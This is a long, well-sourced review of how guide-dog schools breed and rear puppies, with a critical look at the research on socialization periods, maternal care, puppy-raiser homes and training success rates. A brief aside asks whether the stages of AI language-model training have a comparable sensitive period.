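# Maternal care and early rearing of guide dogs, and whether AI training has a comparable stage

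## How guide dogs are bred, reared and trained

A guide dog leads a blind or visually impaired person along streets, around obstacles and across roads. Most guide dogs are Labrador Retrievers, Golden Retrievers, German Shepherds or crosses of these breeds, and large guide dog schools breed most of their own puppies. The Seeing Eye, which opened in 1929 and is now based in New Jersey, was the first guide dog school in the United States. Guide Dogs, a British charity that began in 1931, is the largest in the world.

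A guide dog school chooses which dogs to breed. Each puppy nurses from its mother, then leaves her and grows up in a volunteer's home until it is about fourteen months old, when the school's instructors start teaching it to work in harness. Since the 1940s, researchers have asked whether events in those months affect which dogs succeed. The question is hard to answer, mainly because a mother gives her puppies both genes and care, and either may explain why a puppy turns out well.

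### From mating to harness

Staff at The Seeing Eye choose each puppy's parents. *Breeding values and index creation for health and behavior traits* (Thorsrud, Evans and colleagues, 2025) reports that the school was the first guide-dog organization to use estimated breeding values, in the early 1980s. An estimated breeding value predicts what an animal will pass on to its offspring for a given trait, based on its own records and those of its relatives. The dams (mothers of litters) observed for *Characterizing Early Maternal Style in a Population of Guide Dogs* (Bray, Sammel and colleagues, 2017) grew up in volunteers' homes and did two months of guide training before staff chose them for breeding based on health, behavior and genetic diversity. A dam's own upbringing, as well as her genes, may therefore affect how she treats a litter. These colonies rarely breed from outside dogs. *How A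 Dog Is Selected To Become A Breeder* (2017), from the American school Guide Dogs for the Blind, reports that 95% of the school's puppies come from its own stock.

About 63 days after mating, the dam gives birth in a plastic children's pool lined with blankets, with a veterinary technician in attendance. The average litter is about seven. The Seeing Eye's *The First Weeks* (2024) describes heated floors, calming music, and staff who weigh and handle the puppies every day. The dam decides how long she stays in the pool, how much she licks the puppies and in what position she nurses. The school's brochure describes some mothers as "hyper-vigilant" and others as more relaxed. Staff intervene little in the dam's care, but if she has a large litter, such as eleven puppies, they move some to another dam with a smaller litter.

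Weaning is gradual. The puppies start on softened kibble while they are still nursing, and from four weeks of age they spend part of each day away from the dam in a play room with stairs, artificial turf and replica curbs. At five weeks the dam returns to the breeding wing. The puppies stay with their littermates and the staff for two or three more weeks, during which the staff control nearly all of the rearing conditions and could change nearly any of them.

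At seven or eight weeks the puppy moves to the home of a puppy raiser, a volunteer who keeps it until it is 13 to 16 months old. The Seeing Eye has run its raising program since 1942. Raisers teach house manners and basic obedience, and take the puppy to shops, parades, buses and offices. The school sets the method through local clubs and paid coordinators, and can move the puppy to another family if a placement goes badly. The Seeing Eye asks raisers to use praise and patience but no food (*Puppy Raising*, 2024), whereas Guiding Eyes for the Blind, in New York, builds its program on play and food rewards (*Fact Sheet*, 2026).

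The puppy's daily experiences depend on the raiser, though. Mai, Howell and colleagues (2020) interviewed 17 raisers and program staff in seven countries for *Raising an Assistance Dog Puppy*, and they stress how much control raisers have over these experiences. They also cite an earlier interview study of nine first-time raisers, some of whom relaxed the school's rules when things got difficult. Schools can write instructions for this year, but they have limited means of checking what happened during it.

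When the dog returns, it spends the first month readjusting to kennel life, according to The Seeing Eye's *Training* (2024). Veterinarians X-ray its joints, and kennel staff watch for dogs too anxious to adapt. Dogs that are not potential breeders are spayed or neutered. An instructor with a group of seven to nine dogs then works with each for four months, first on obedience, then on town routes. The dog learns to allow for the height and width of a person beside it, to cross a road in a straight line, and to refuse a command that would put the pair in danger. Halfway through, and again at the start of the fourth month, the instructor walks a route blindfolded to avoid cueing the dog unintentionally.

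Finally, instructors match each dog with a user by comparing the dog's walking speed and pull with what the user needs. They do this partly by holding the dog's end of the harness and guiding the user themselves. A first-time user trains with the new dog for 25 days. Dogs released from the program for behavior or health go to other service organizations, police or search-and-rescue work, or adopters.

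In the British program, rearing took up roughly two thirds of a guide dog's life before it qualified. *An evidence-based decision assistance model for predicting training outcome* (Harvey, Craigon and colleagues, 2017) reports that the dogs entered formal training at a mean age of 14.4 months and that those that qualified did so at 22.0 months. The program tests puppies at six to eight weeks and aims to drop about 3% of them then. Yet of the dogs that had gone to volunteer homes, it released 27% for behavioral reasons in 2013, and 72% of those releases came during formal training, the most expensive stage.

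Good and poor guide dog candidates already differ somewhat before harness training begins, so a dog that fails in training may not have failed because of it. Harvey and colleagues had supervisors rate each dog at 5, 8 and 12 months on traits such as distractibility and general anxiety. The ratings were fairly stable over time, and every trait was associated with later success or release at one or more of these ages. The questionnaire was only modestly useful for screening, since its warning thresholds identified just 8.4% of the dogs that the school later released for behavior. The ratings also do not show whether the early differences came from the parents' genes, the dam's care or the volunteer's home.

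### Success rates and their denominators

Published success rates for guide and assistance dogs run from about a third to about 70%, and a good part of that spread is arithmetic. Harvey and colleagues tracked all 1,401 dogs in the British program born between December 2011 and the first day of 2013. Of these, 816 qualified as guides and 74 became breeding stock. The school released 384 for behavior, 103 for health and 8 for both; another 8 died and 8 went to other organizations. From that one group of dogs it is possible to calculate at least four success rates:

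| Successes | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Guides (816) | All dogs in the program (1,401) | 58% |
| Guides and breeders (890) | All dogs in the program (1,401) | 64% |
| Guides (816) | Guides and behavioral releases (1,200) | 68% |
| Guides and breeders (890) | Guides, breeders and behavioral releases (1,274) | 70% |

A school could honestly publish any of the four.

Success rates for The Seeing Eye also vary, as do the groups of dogs they cover. *Effects of maternal investment, temperament, and cognition on guide dog success* (Bray and colleagues, 2017) gives the figure that researchers tend to quote, about 70% of dogs that enter training. The Seeing Eye's *Our Mission* (2026) gives about 60% of dogs that return for formal training, counting breeders as successes. Its *By the Numbers* (2024) also gives 60%, but "of puppies", and its brochure on puppy raising says about 65% of dogs complete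 the whole program.

These figures cannot all be percentages of the same group of dogs. The school breeds about 500 puppies a year and forms at most 230 partnerships, which is 46% of births. Counting the puppies kept as replacements for its roughly 70 breeding dogs would add only a few percentage points. So 60% is believable as a share of the dogs that return for training, but looks too high as a share of all puppies born. It is unclear whether fewer dogs succeed now than in 2017 or the school has changed how it counts.

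Guiding Eyes for the Blind's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives unusually full figures for each step. In the year to September 2025 the school had 366 births, placed 343 puppies with raisers, started 253 dogs in formal training and graduated 137. Another 35 dogs joined the breeding colony and 36 went to other careers. The number of graduates was 54% of the number of dogs that started training and 37% of the number of births. But these figures count dogs at different stages in the same year, and a dog that graduated in 2025 was probably born in 2023. The school's fact sheet describes more than 500 births as a normal year, and 137 graduates would be 27% of 500 births.

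Lower success rates usually cover other kinds of work as well. The AKC Canine Health Foundation's grant summary *The Effects of Early Life Experience on Working Dog Temperament and Cognition* gives "around 35%" for dogs bred for working roles in general. That figure isn't comparable with The Seeing Eye's 70%, because the two cover different jobs and count from different starting points. *Predictive Models of Assistance Dog Training Outcomes* (Bray, Levy and colleagues, 2019) reports a 13-year average of 43% for Canine Companions, an American organization that trains service dogs for people with physical disabilities, even after excluding breeders and medical releases.

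*Predicting guide dog career success using machine learning and large language models* (Solomon, Shamis and colleagues, 2026) used records for 990 dogs in Israel assessed just before formal training, of which 314 (32%) became guides or breeders. The other 676, which the analysis counts as failures, include dogs that became service dogs, an outcome Canine Companions would call a success. *Enhancing the Selection and Performance of Working Dogs* (Bray, Otto and colleagues, 2021) estimates that 50 to 70% of assistance dogs are released from training, but broad estimates like this do not distinguish such cases.

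Standards also vary between schools. *Rejections in an non-purpose bred assistance dog population* reports that a program that took its dogs from the general population rejected 40% of them, a lower rate than at Canine Companions. The paper's explanation is that an organization with its own supply of puppies can be stricter. That seems right, so a gap between two schools is poor evidence about how either one rears its dogs. Comparisons between dogs in one school, judged by the same staff against the same standard, are much better evidence.

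### Four terms

Most of the research reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. Serpell and Duffy (2016), in *Aspects of Juvenile and Adolescent Environment Predict Aggression and Fear*, estimated that a puppy had a 0.57 chance of succeeding in training if its raiser reported that no person had frightened it, and a 0.37 chance if the raiser reported that someone had. The odds of success were therefore about 1.33 (0.57/0.43) for the first group and 0.59 (0.37/0.63) for the second, which gives an odds ratio of about 0.44 (the published value, from unrounded numbers, is 0.446). An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The ratio of the two chances is 0.65, so frightened puppies were about 65% as likely to succeed as the others, not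 45%. The result does not establish that the fright did the harm, since a nervous puppy is easier to frighten.

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that is due to additive genetic differences, the kind that parents pass on in a predictable way. In symbols, h² = V_A / V_P, where V_A is the additive genetic variance and V_P the total variance of the trait. Suppose that h² is 0.20 and a school breeds only from dogs that score one point above average on calmness. Their puppies should then average about 0.2 points above the old mean. Riser, Russenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Genomic information increases prediction accuracy of behavior traits of Labrador Retrievers*, estimated heritabilities of 0.08 to 0.21 for 17 behavior traits, using staff scores from Guiding Eyes and an Australian school. (They give the number of dogs as 4,841 in the abstract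 and 11,381 in the methods.)

Older estimates are much higher. *Advancing Genetic Selection and Behavioral Genomics of Working Dogs Through Collaborative Science* includes a table of Guiding Eyes data with heritabilities of 47% for sensitivity to the harness and 46% for success in the program. Riser and colleagues note that heritability is specific to a population, and that years of selection may have reduced the genetic variance. Even when heritability is low, rearing does not account for all the remaining variation, because some of it comes from scoring errors and chance.

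A maternal effect is a mother's influence on her offspring beyond the genes she passes on. If a dam has too little milk, her puppies may be small at five weeks whatever genes for growth they carry. Maternal and genetic effects on behavior are harder to separate, because a calm dam may both pass on genes for calmness and nurse calmly. The Seeing Eye moves some puppies from very large litters to other dams so that they get fed. These puppies get genes from one dam and care from another, which would help a researcher separate the two effects. The statistical model that Riser and colleagues used has no separate term for dam or litter, so some similarities between littermates that come from early care could appear genetic.

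A sensitive period is a limited time when an experience has a larger or more lasting effect than it would later. For example, the early weeks would be a sensitive period for a dog's response to strangers if ten friendly meetings at six weeks left it at ease with people for life, while the same ten meetings at ten months made little difference. *Levels of maternal care in dogs affect adult offspring temperament* (Foyer, Wilsson and Jensen, 2016) notes that a newborn puppy's nervous system is still very immature, which makes a sensitive period plausible. To demonstrate one, researchers would have to give the same experience to different puppies at different ages and compare them afterward.

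AI language models are also trained in stages, which raises the same question about timing. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict text from a very broad collection. Many developers now follow this with mid-training, which uses more selected data. Post-training then shapes the model for use through methods such as fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to scores for its output. The question is whether mid-training, or the order of the data more generally, affects a model in anything like the way rearing may affect a dog, so that the same material has a different and lasting effect because of when it is introduced.

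## Kennel life, foster homes and the socialization period, 1940s to 1960s

The idea that puppies have a sensitive period for getting used to people came out of a program on genes and social behavior in dogs, which the Roscoe B. Jackson Memorial Laboratory in Bar Harbor, Maine, began in 1945. John Paul Scott ran the program and later wrote its main book with his colleague John Fuller. A Rockefeller grant funded the work. According to Goodnewsforpets' *There Was No Friend as Loyal to Dogs as John Paul Scott*, the grant's purpose was to learn about human behavior. Dewsbury (2012), in *A History of the Behavior Program at the Jackson Laboratory*, describes about 300 dogs of five pure breeds, which the staff reared under controlled conditions and tested on a fixed schedule.

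Scott explained in *Critical Periods in the Development of Social Behavior in Puppies* (1958) that his group had followed puppies' development to find the ages at which heredity had the most effect. They noticed that the puppies' surroundings seemed to matter more than usual at certain ages, and called this the critical period hypothesis. Strictly, a critical period is a sensitive period that ends, after which a puppy can't make up for what it missed. The distinction matters to a guide dog school because a puppy that starts late can still catch up with more work if its sensitivity has only declined, but not if the period has ended.

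### What the California school changed

Guide Dogs for the Blind, in San Rafael, California, opened in 1942, and its founders searched American and European kennels for good dogs. Between 1942 and 1947 the school started training hundreds of dogs, but only 35 finished. Clarence Pfaffenberger, the school's volunteer director of research, told Sports Illustrated (*A New Lead to Superdogs*, 1960) that even among carefully screened adults, seldom more than two in ten reached the school's standard. He wanted a test that would identify good candidates as puppies. Nobody he met at dog shows and field trials had one, so he went to Bar Harbor and asked Scott.

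The school began using a puppy test in 1947. According to Sports Illustrated, by 1960 a litter stayed with its mother in a small puppy room until five weeks of age and then moved with her to a kennel with an outdoor run. Until the seventh week the puppies met only the few workers who cleaned the runs and brought food. From eight weeks, each puppy had half an hour of informal training once a week. A trainer walked it on a leash, showed it how to sit, heel and come, and rolled a rubber ball for it to fetch. Pfaffenberger thought fetching revealed a puppy's willingness to please. The puppy then met strangers, new noises and animals such as cats, while two observers scored its responses from zero to five.

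At the end of the twelfth week, a board of eight judges watched the puppy on a mock city block with curbs, a hydrant and people walking by. Someone pushed a handcart straight at the puppy and stopped just past it, and a handler then led the puppy back to the cart. The judges wanted a puppy that moved out of the way quickly and showed no fear.

After two years of comparing scores with later results, Pfaffenberger believed he could predict fairly well which puppies would succeed. But many puppies failed the test or barely passed. He and the Bar Harbor researchers decided that the dogs were at fault, so the school began breeding only from the highest scorers, even though these were often related to each other. It built its German Shepherd line around one male, Frankie of Ledge Acres, who by 1960 had contributed half the inheritance of most of the school's shepherd litters.

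The school also concluded that a puppy had to be living with a family by 12 or 13 weeks of age. The Seeing Eye was already using foster homes, but Pfaffenberger added the deadline and a study that seemed to justify it.

Sports Illustrated reported a 90% success rate for the whole program, up from 20 to 25%. The magazine applied the 90% to all puppies bred at the school, which is hard to believe because the school had been rejecting many of them at 12 weeks. The figure more likely covers dogs that had passed the puppy test. Modern schools report much lower success rates. The school had also changed its source of dogs, its breeding, its selection and its rearing within a few years, so the rise doesn't isolate the effect of the homes. Pfaffenberger needed to compare the school's own puppies with one another to measure that effect.

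### The puppies that waited in the kennel

Pfaffenberger and Scott published that comparison in 1959 as *The Relationship between Delayed Socialization and Trainability in Guide Dogs*. They looked at how long puppies had stayed in the kennel past 12 weeks and whether they later passed guide dog training. *Canine Socialisation*, a systematic review by McEvoy, Baqueiro Espinosa and colleagues (2022), summarizes the results for 80 dogs. Of the 40 that went to homes at 12 weeks, about 90% passed. The 22 that stayed up to two weeks longer did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 18 that stayed more than two extra weeks did much worse, a highly significant difference.

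The review gives no pass rate for those 18 dogs, but an upper limit can be calculated. If 36 of the 40 early dogs passed and "highly significant" means the usual 1% level, then by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small groups, at most 10 of the 18 late dogs (56%) could have passed. The real figure may be a good deal lower. Any rate for a group this small is imprecise, because each dog changes it by more than five points.

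Magazines soon covered the finding. Science News' *Dogs Too Long in Kennels Fail the Blind* reported it in December 1959, and the next year Pfaffenberger told Sports Illustrated there was "no question" that long isolation in kennels had ruined many fine dogs.

The late puppies, though, may have been different from the start. McEvoy and colleagues describe the result as a correlation, and nothing in their account suggests that the school chose at random which puppies would wait. If families or staff picked the boldest puppies first, the shy ones would have stayed longest and failed most often, even if the kennel did them no harm. At about seven puppies to a litter, 18 dogs could also come from as few as three litters, and one nervous sire or dam could account for much of the gap. The school's breeding stock was also improving during these years, so if most of the long waits happened early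 on, the late puppies would have had worse parents.

The puppy test offers some protection against this, since dogs kept for training had presumably all passed it, but only to the extent that the test predicted success. The same school has since tried a modern standardized test on 249 puppies, and Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Does a Standardized Test of Puppy Behavior Predict Guide Dog Success?* reports that it did not reliably predict which would succeed. The 1950s test was different and may have been better, but two puppies with equal scores at 12 weeks were not necessarily equally good prospects.

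If the kennel did do the damage, the result is an odd fit for the theory it made famous. All 80 puppies lived in the same place from 3 to 12 weeks of age, so they went through most of the socialization period under much the same conditions, and their rearing differed only afterward. If the routine described in 1960 also applied to these dogs, the early group spent those weeks in a kennel with half an hour of training a week, and about 90% of them still became guide dogs. That suggests a puppy needs rather little contact with people before 12 weeks, provided it gets a lot soon after.

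Fuller reached a similar view in 1967. According to McEvoy and colleagues, he claimed that two 20-minute sessions a week between 3 and 12 weeks of age were enough to socialize a puppy. They object that he judged this by how laboratory dogs responded to an experimenter in a controlled setting, which is very different from coping with a busy street. The objection applies less to Pfaffenberger's work, because his dogs had to pass guide dog training.

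So any harm to the late puppies came from what happened after 12 weeks. The sensitive period may last longer than that, or puppies may lose some of their ease with people when contact drops off, as it easily could have once the weekly sessions ended and a puppy was waiting for a home. The kennel study can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Eight litters in a field

Freedman, King and Elliot (1961), in *Critical period in the social development of dogs*, came much closer to properly testing the effect of timing, because they gave similar experiences to puppies of different ages. They kept eight litters, five of Cocker Spaniels and three of Beagles, with their mothers in fenced one-acre fields. The puppies saw no people, and food and water came through openings in the fence.

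The researchers took some of the puppies indoors for a week when they were 2, 3, 5, 7 or 9 weeks old. A person played with each puppy and cared for it in three half-hour sessions a day. After the week, the puppy went back to the field. Five control puppies stayed in the field until 14 weeks of age, when every puppy came indoors for two weeks of tests.

The group sizes in the table come from McEvoy and colleagues, and the reactions come from *Why you need to socialize your puppy* (2016), a detailed account of the experiment.

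| Age at first contact | Puppies | Response to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 6 | Too young to do much |
| 3 weeks | 6 | Spent most of the daily 10-minute test pawing, mouthing and biting the experimenter |
| 5 weeks | 7 | Wary, then warmed up within one play session |
| 7 weeks | 7 | Wary, then warmed up within two days |
| 9 weeks | 3 | Wary, then warmed up within three days |
| 14 weeks (controls) | 5 | Withdrew strongly from people |

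The researchers concluded that puppies were most receptive in the seventh week, and that the critical period for socialization to people began at about 2½ weeks and ended between 9 and 13 weeks. They wrote that a puppy that had not met people before 14 weeks could not form normal relationships with them later.

This design addresses the main weakness of the kennel study. The researchers decided when each puppy would meet people and had littermates do so at different ages, so differences in parents or in a mother's care are unlikely to explain the pattern. The controls also differed greatly from the other puppies. Together, these points make the experiment good evidence that a puppy needs some human contact in its first three months.

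The evidence about exact ages is much weaker. McEvoy and colleagues report that the puppies taken at nine weeks were the most attracted to the handler in the final tests, while the original paper favored the seventh week. The nine-week group had three puppies, so it would be unwise to choose between the two ages.

The puppies that met people later also had a shorter wait before testing. The nine-week group went back to the field at 10 weeks and took the tests about a month later, whereas the three-week group had been away from people for ten weeks before testing. A puppy that met people at nine weeks may have done well simply because it had met them recently. To separate the effects of age and delay, the researchers would have had to test every group after the same interval.

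Up to nine weeks of age, the later puppies first met people, the longer they took to warm to them. Three-week-olds needed no warming up, five-week-olds needed one session, and nine-week-olds needed three days, but all of them warmed to people. The experiment had no group that first met people at 11 or 13 weeks, so it can't show whether this gradual decline continues after nine weeks or the socialization window closes abruptly.

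The claim that 14 weeks was permanently too late has even less evidence behind it. The researchers picked one control puppy at random and petted it every day for three months, and it improved only slightly. *Why you need to socialize your puppy* points out that a trainer today would introduce people gradually and pair them with things the dog likes, and that forced petting may make a frightened dog worse. The puppy's slight improvement is therefore weak evidence that no other method would have worked.

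McEvoy and colleagues object more broadly that isolation experiments cannot separate the benefit of meeting people from the trauma of being isolated. This was a serious problem in some work of the period. At McGill University, for example, Donald Hebb's group kept some puppies in closed cages until they were seven and a half months old, and the dogs later did badly in mazes as well as with people. The problem seems less serious for the field puppies, because they had their mother, their littermates and an acre of ground.

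A bigger problem is that the controls first encountered people and buildings at the same time, at 14 weeks, while all the other puppies had already spent a week inside. Some of the controls' apparent fear of people may have been fear of being indoors.

### Scott and Fuller's stages

Scott and Fuller brought the Bar Harbor work together in *Genetics and the Social Behaviour of the Dog* (1965). Most of the book is about heredity. They compared five breeds, crossed Basenjis with Cocker Spaniels to trace how traits were inherited, and found that heredity affected almost every trait they tested. Heritability averaged about 27%, which left much of the variation to other causes.

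They also divided a puppy's development into stages. The ages below are those McEvoy and colleagues give for the modern version, which adds the time before birth. Details of the newborn and transition stages come from Chastant (2026), in *Developmental programming in dogs*.

| Stage | Age | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Prenatal | About nine weeks of pregnancy | The puppy develops in the womb |
| Neonatal | Birth to 2 weeks | The puppy is blind and deaf, and needs its mother's licking to urinate and defecate |
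| Transition | 2 to 3 weeks | Eyes and ears open, and the puppy becomes more mobile |
| Socialization | 3 to 12 weeks | The puppy forms attachments to dogs, people and places |
| Juvenile | 12 weeks to 6 months | The puppy grows toward sexual maturity |
| Pubertal | 7 to 24 months | The dog matures sexually |

The start of the socialization stage has a clear physical basis, because a puppy that cannot see or hear cannot get used to strangers. Scott and Fuller had no comparable physical marker for the end, so they based it on behavior. Puppies were most willing to approach an unfamiliar person between three and five weeks of age and became steadily less willing after that. Because the decline was steady, with no obvious cutoff, setting the end at 12 weeks was a judgment.

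They thought puppies became attached to places during the same weeks, which they called localization, and they wondered whether the two kinds of attachment were one process. This gives another way to read the kennel study. A puppy that stays in a kennel for 15 or 16 weeks may be at ease with people but find everything outside the kennel alarming, and a guide dog works almost entirely in unfamiliar places.

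This work led to two practical rules. A puppy should go to its new home at six to eight weeks, and it should be introduced to the conditions of its adult life before it is three or four months old. Guide dog schools now follow the first rule, placing puppies about a month earlier than Pfaffenberger, who kept his until 12 weeks so that he could finish testing them.

These rules are popular, but it is uncertain how far they should apply to guide dogs. According to a critique published by the American Kennel Club, the five Bar Harbor breeds were all small, and the dogs grew up in a laboratory instead of family homes. None of the five was a Labrador, a Golden Retriever or a German Shepherd. The timing of the socialization period also seems to differ between breeds. McEvoy and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Cavalier King Charles Spaniels entered it significantly later than German Shepherds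 and Yorkshire Terriers, but they add that nobody has compared the timing systematically across all breeds.

### The period in current reviews

Researchers now mostly call these periods "sensitive," where Scott called them "critical." McEvoy and colleagues explain that the term changed because later experience can still alter the behavior a dog acquires in these weeks. Serpell, Duffy and Jagoe (2016), in *Becoming a dog*, keep the older word but put it in quotation marks. They describe these as periods when puppies are unusually sensitive to their surroundings, which is a weaker claim than saying that an opportunity ends.

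Sources still differ on the dates of the socialization period. McEvoy and colleagues give the commonly accepted period as 3 to about 12 weeks, but used 3 to 14 weeks to decide which studies to include. Scott told Sports Illustrated that a puppy needed proper socialization from 3 to 16 weeks. The broader range of about 2.5 to 14 weeks matches the field experiment by Freedman and colleagues, who put the start at 2.5 weeks and brought in their controls at 14.

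Chastant instead defines the most important window as the first 120 days after conception, which ends when the puppy is about two months old. Chastant starts from the first 1,000 days of human life, from conception to age two, and converts them with a formula based on chemical changes to DNA that accumulate with age: human age = 16 ln(dog age) + 31, in years. A human age of 2 gives a dog age of about 0.16 years, or 60 days, and pregnancy adds roughly another 60. The arithmetic is correct, but it converts a human window into dog years and doesn't test when puppies respond most to experience. Chastant also considers growth and lifelong health, not just behavior, so this window and the socialization period are not really estimates of the same thing.

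Researchers are unlikely to get better dates by repeating the field experiment. McEvoy and colleagues note that keeping puppies from people would now be considered unethical because the early results were so stark. Later trials have mostly given some puppies extra experience on top of a decent upbringing. These trials can show whether more contact helps, but they provide little evidence about when the effects of too little contact become permanent.

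*Critical periods of socialization and impact on temperament of the dog* (2023), a set of slides from IWDBA, an association of working-dog breeders, describes 30 Guiding Eyes for the Blind puppies that spent ten weeks in an unplanned quarantine. The slides compare groups by how many puppies the school needed for each success, and conclude that early socialization and good raising between 8 and 16 weeks can increase success. That range runs past the usual end of the socialization period, as the kennel study did.

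Serpell and Duffy write that adolescence, from about six months to one or two years of age, is probably the period whose effects on adult behavior are most poorly studied. A guide dog spends most of this period in a puppy raiser's home.

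## Puppy-raiser homes and training outcomes, 2000s to 2020s

Much of the evidence on this year at home comes from forms that The Seeing Eye collects routinely. Raisers rate their dog on the C-BARQ, a standard behavior questionnaire, at about 6 and 12 months of age. Shortly before the dog returns for training, raisers fill in a Puppy-Raiser Report about who lives in the home, how many guide dog puppies they have raised before, and what the puppy has experienced. Serpell and Duffy compared these forms with the school's records of what became of 978 dogs.

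All the puppies spent their first seven or eight weeks at the school in similar conditions, so their surroundings differed most later. This still doesn't isolate the effect of the homes, because dams differ in how they treat their litters before placement, and the analysis accounted for no genetic differences except breed.

### Frights, pets and success in training

Serpell and Duffy first tested the household factors one at a time, then put the more promising ones into a single statistical model and removed those that added little. The table shows the factors that remained when they compared dogs that succeeded with dogs the school released. The 95% interval is the range of odds ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

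| Factor | Odds ratio for success | 95% interval | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person had frightened the puppy | 0.446 | 0.245 to 0.812 | 37%, against 57% with no fright |
| Other dogs in the home | 1.525 | 1.005 to 2.315 | 49%, against 38% with no other pets |
| Other pets but no dogs | 1.884 | 1.144 to 3.103 | 54%, against 38% with no other pets |
| Each earlier guide dog puppy raised | 1.032 | 0.999 to 1.065 | Not given |

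Under the ratio for experience, each earlier puppy multiplies the odds of success by 1.032, so ten would multiply them by about 1.37 and raise a 50% chance of success to 58%. However, the result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance (p = 0.054), and its interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

The percentages for pets look low for this school because the model averages its estimates as if people had frightened half of the puppies. The width of the interval for frights implies that the real number was only about 50. If a fright did cut each of those puppies' chance of success by 20 percentage points, preventing every fright would have produced about ten more successes among the 978 dogs. Frights could therefore explain very little of why guide dogs fail, even if they greatly affected individual puppies.

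The results for training success are also statistically fragile. Serpell and Duffy ran eight analyses of behavior, and because some links would turn up by chance, they marked which behavior results met a stricter cutoff of about 0.006. None of the results for success meets that cutoff. Frights came closest, with a p-value of 0.008, and the p-value for other dogs in the home was 0.047.

Puppies in homes with other pets but no dog did at least as well as puppies in homes with dogs, which counts against the idea that the pet results come from puppies learning good behavior from an older dog. Living with any animal may teach a puppy to ignore distractions, or people who already keep pets may be better at raising puppies, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

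### Fear and aggression at 12 months

The links with behavior were generally stronger. Serpell and Duffy counted a type of fear or aggression as present if the raiser gave the dog any score above zero, so one mild reaction in one situation was enough. By that measure, 29% of the puppies that a person had frightened were afraid of strangers at 12 months, compared with 8% of the others (odds ratio 4.60). Puppies that an unfamiliar dog had attacked or threatened were more often afraid of other dogs (51% against 40%) and more often aggressive toward strangers (42% against 31%). However, threats from dogs did not remain in the model for success, so an experience can be associated with greater fear without being clearly linked to graduation.

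The raiser's experience mattered more here too. About 41% of dogs with first-time raisers showed some aggression toward household members, compared with 16% of dogs whose raisers had brought up five or more puppies. For sensitivity to touch, the figures were 73% and 52%. But raisers with three or four earlier puppies reported more household aggression than raisers with one or two.

Puppies raised with other dogs were also much less likely to be aggressive toward the household, at about 15% against 34% in homes with no other pets. (The paper prints the first figure as 0.015, but the odds ratio of 0.35 shows that it should be 0.15.) Pets other than dogs made no difference to this aggression, but homes with them had the highest odds ratio for success, so reduced aggression toward the family can't explain why puppies from those homes did well.

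The stronger links arise partly because the same person supplied both pieces of information being compared. For example, a raiser who reported that a dog had been frightened also rated its fear of strangers. A raiser with five earlier puppies may have given a growl a lower score than a beginner would, because it seemed less alarming. The school's staff decide whether a dog succeeds in training, so lenient scoring by a raiser can't by itself create a link with success. Raisers' experience was strongly linked to their ratings but only weakly to success. Experienced raisers may rate more leniently, or they may improve behaviors that seldom lead the school to release a dog.

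Some of the changes raisers see in a dog during this year probably have little to do with how they raise it. Serpell and Duffy had ratings of 741 dogs at both 6 and 12 months. Among the German Shepherds, the odds of aggression toward strangers were roughly 2.4 times as high at 12 months as at 6, while the other breeds changed little. Aggression toward household members and problems with being left alone became less common over the same months. A German Shepherd may therefore grow more suspicious of visitors even if its raiser has done nothing differently.

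### Timid puppies and experienced raisers

Serpell and Duffy acknowledge that they can't tell whether frights made dogs fearful or fearful dogs were easier to frighten. A man in a large hat might send a timid puppy behind its raiser's legs while a bold one walks up to sniff him, and only the timid puppy's raiser would report a fright. The timid puppy would also be more likely to fail in training, even without this encounter, because the school's staff would notice its timidity too. Timidity can therefore explain why reported frights are linked to training success as well as to fear.

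Relying on raisers' memories adds to the problem. Raisers completed the report when the dog was about 14 months old, and had to recall whether anyone had ever frightened it. Someone whose dog has become nervous has a reason to search for a cause, while someone with a relaxed dog may have forgotten a similar incident.

Comparing puppies that were rated equally fearful at six months could help with this. If those that had a fright afterward turned out worse, a timid temperament would be a less likely explanation. Researchers would need to know when each fright happened, and the six-month ratings would have to pick up most of the timidity. The dates would also help show whether there is a sensitive period. Serpell and Duffy write that they don't know whether these experiences matter more at particular ages or equally throughout the year.

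Later work gives good reason to think that puppies affect how people raise them. In *Application of an Adapted Behaviour Change Wheel to Assistance Dog Puppy Raising*, Mai, Howell and colleagues (2023) describe eight Australian raisers whom researchers interviewed every month. Some were reluctant to take distractible, high-energy puppies into public places, so those puppies got less practice there than easier ones. Puppies with more outings would therefore behave better at the end of the year even if the outings had no effect.

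The effect of a raiser's experience is similarly uncertain. In their 2020 interview study, Mai and colleagues point out that people whose first puppy turns out well may be more likely to raise another. Experienced raisers would then have better results on average even if nobody improved with practice.

A survey of 499 raisers by DeWitt provides some evidence against this. *Exploring the Experiences of Volunteer Assistance Dog Puppy Raisers* (Morwood, Mai and colleagues, 2023) reports that DeWitt found returning raisers more likely to raise puppies that went on to advanced training, whether or not their first puppy had succeeded. This makes it less likely that early success explains the whole pattern, but patient or skillful people may still be more willing to return, however their first puppy does.

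Schools may also give experienced raisers different puppies than they give new ones. The benefit of experience will look smaller than it is if coordinators send difficult puppies to their best homes, and larger if they reward loyal volunteers with promising puppies. Comparing each raiser's first puppy with the same person's later ones would control for differences between raisers, but not between puppies.

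Raisers' ratings still have some value. *Concurrent and Predictive Criterion Validity of a Puppy Behaviour Questionnaire* reports that British raisers' scores at eight months on five of nine traits were linked to later success or failure, compared with two traits on the C-BARQ. Raisers know a lot about their dogs, but they can't easily know how the same dog would have turned out in another home.

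### British homes and the value of another dog

Harvey, Craigon and colleagues (2016), in *Social rearing environment influences dog behavioral development*, did a similar study in Britain, but they measured only raisers' views of their dogs' behavior, not training results. Raisers rated their dog's behavior at 5, 8 and 12 months by marking each answer on a 100-millimeter line. At 12 months, 224 of them also answered 11 questions about their home and habits.

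Nine of the 11 answers were weakly linked to behavior, and the final statistical models explained between 2.3% and 8.5% of the variation in scores. A dog's distractibility score was about 0.6 points lower out of 100 for each puppy its raiser had brought up before. Excitability scores were about six points higher for each child in the home.

Scores also depended somewhat on who gave them. The researchers asked pairs of people from the same household to rate a dog without conferring. They accepted any scale with agreement above 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement, and one of their five new scales did not meet even that threshold.

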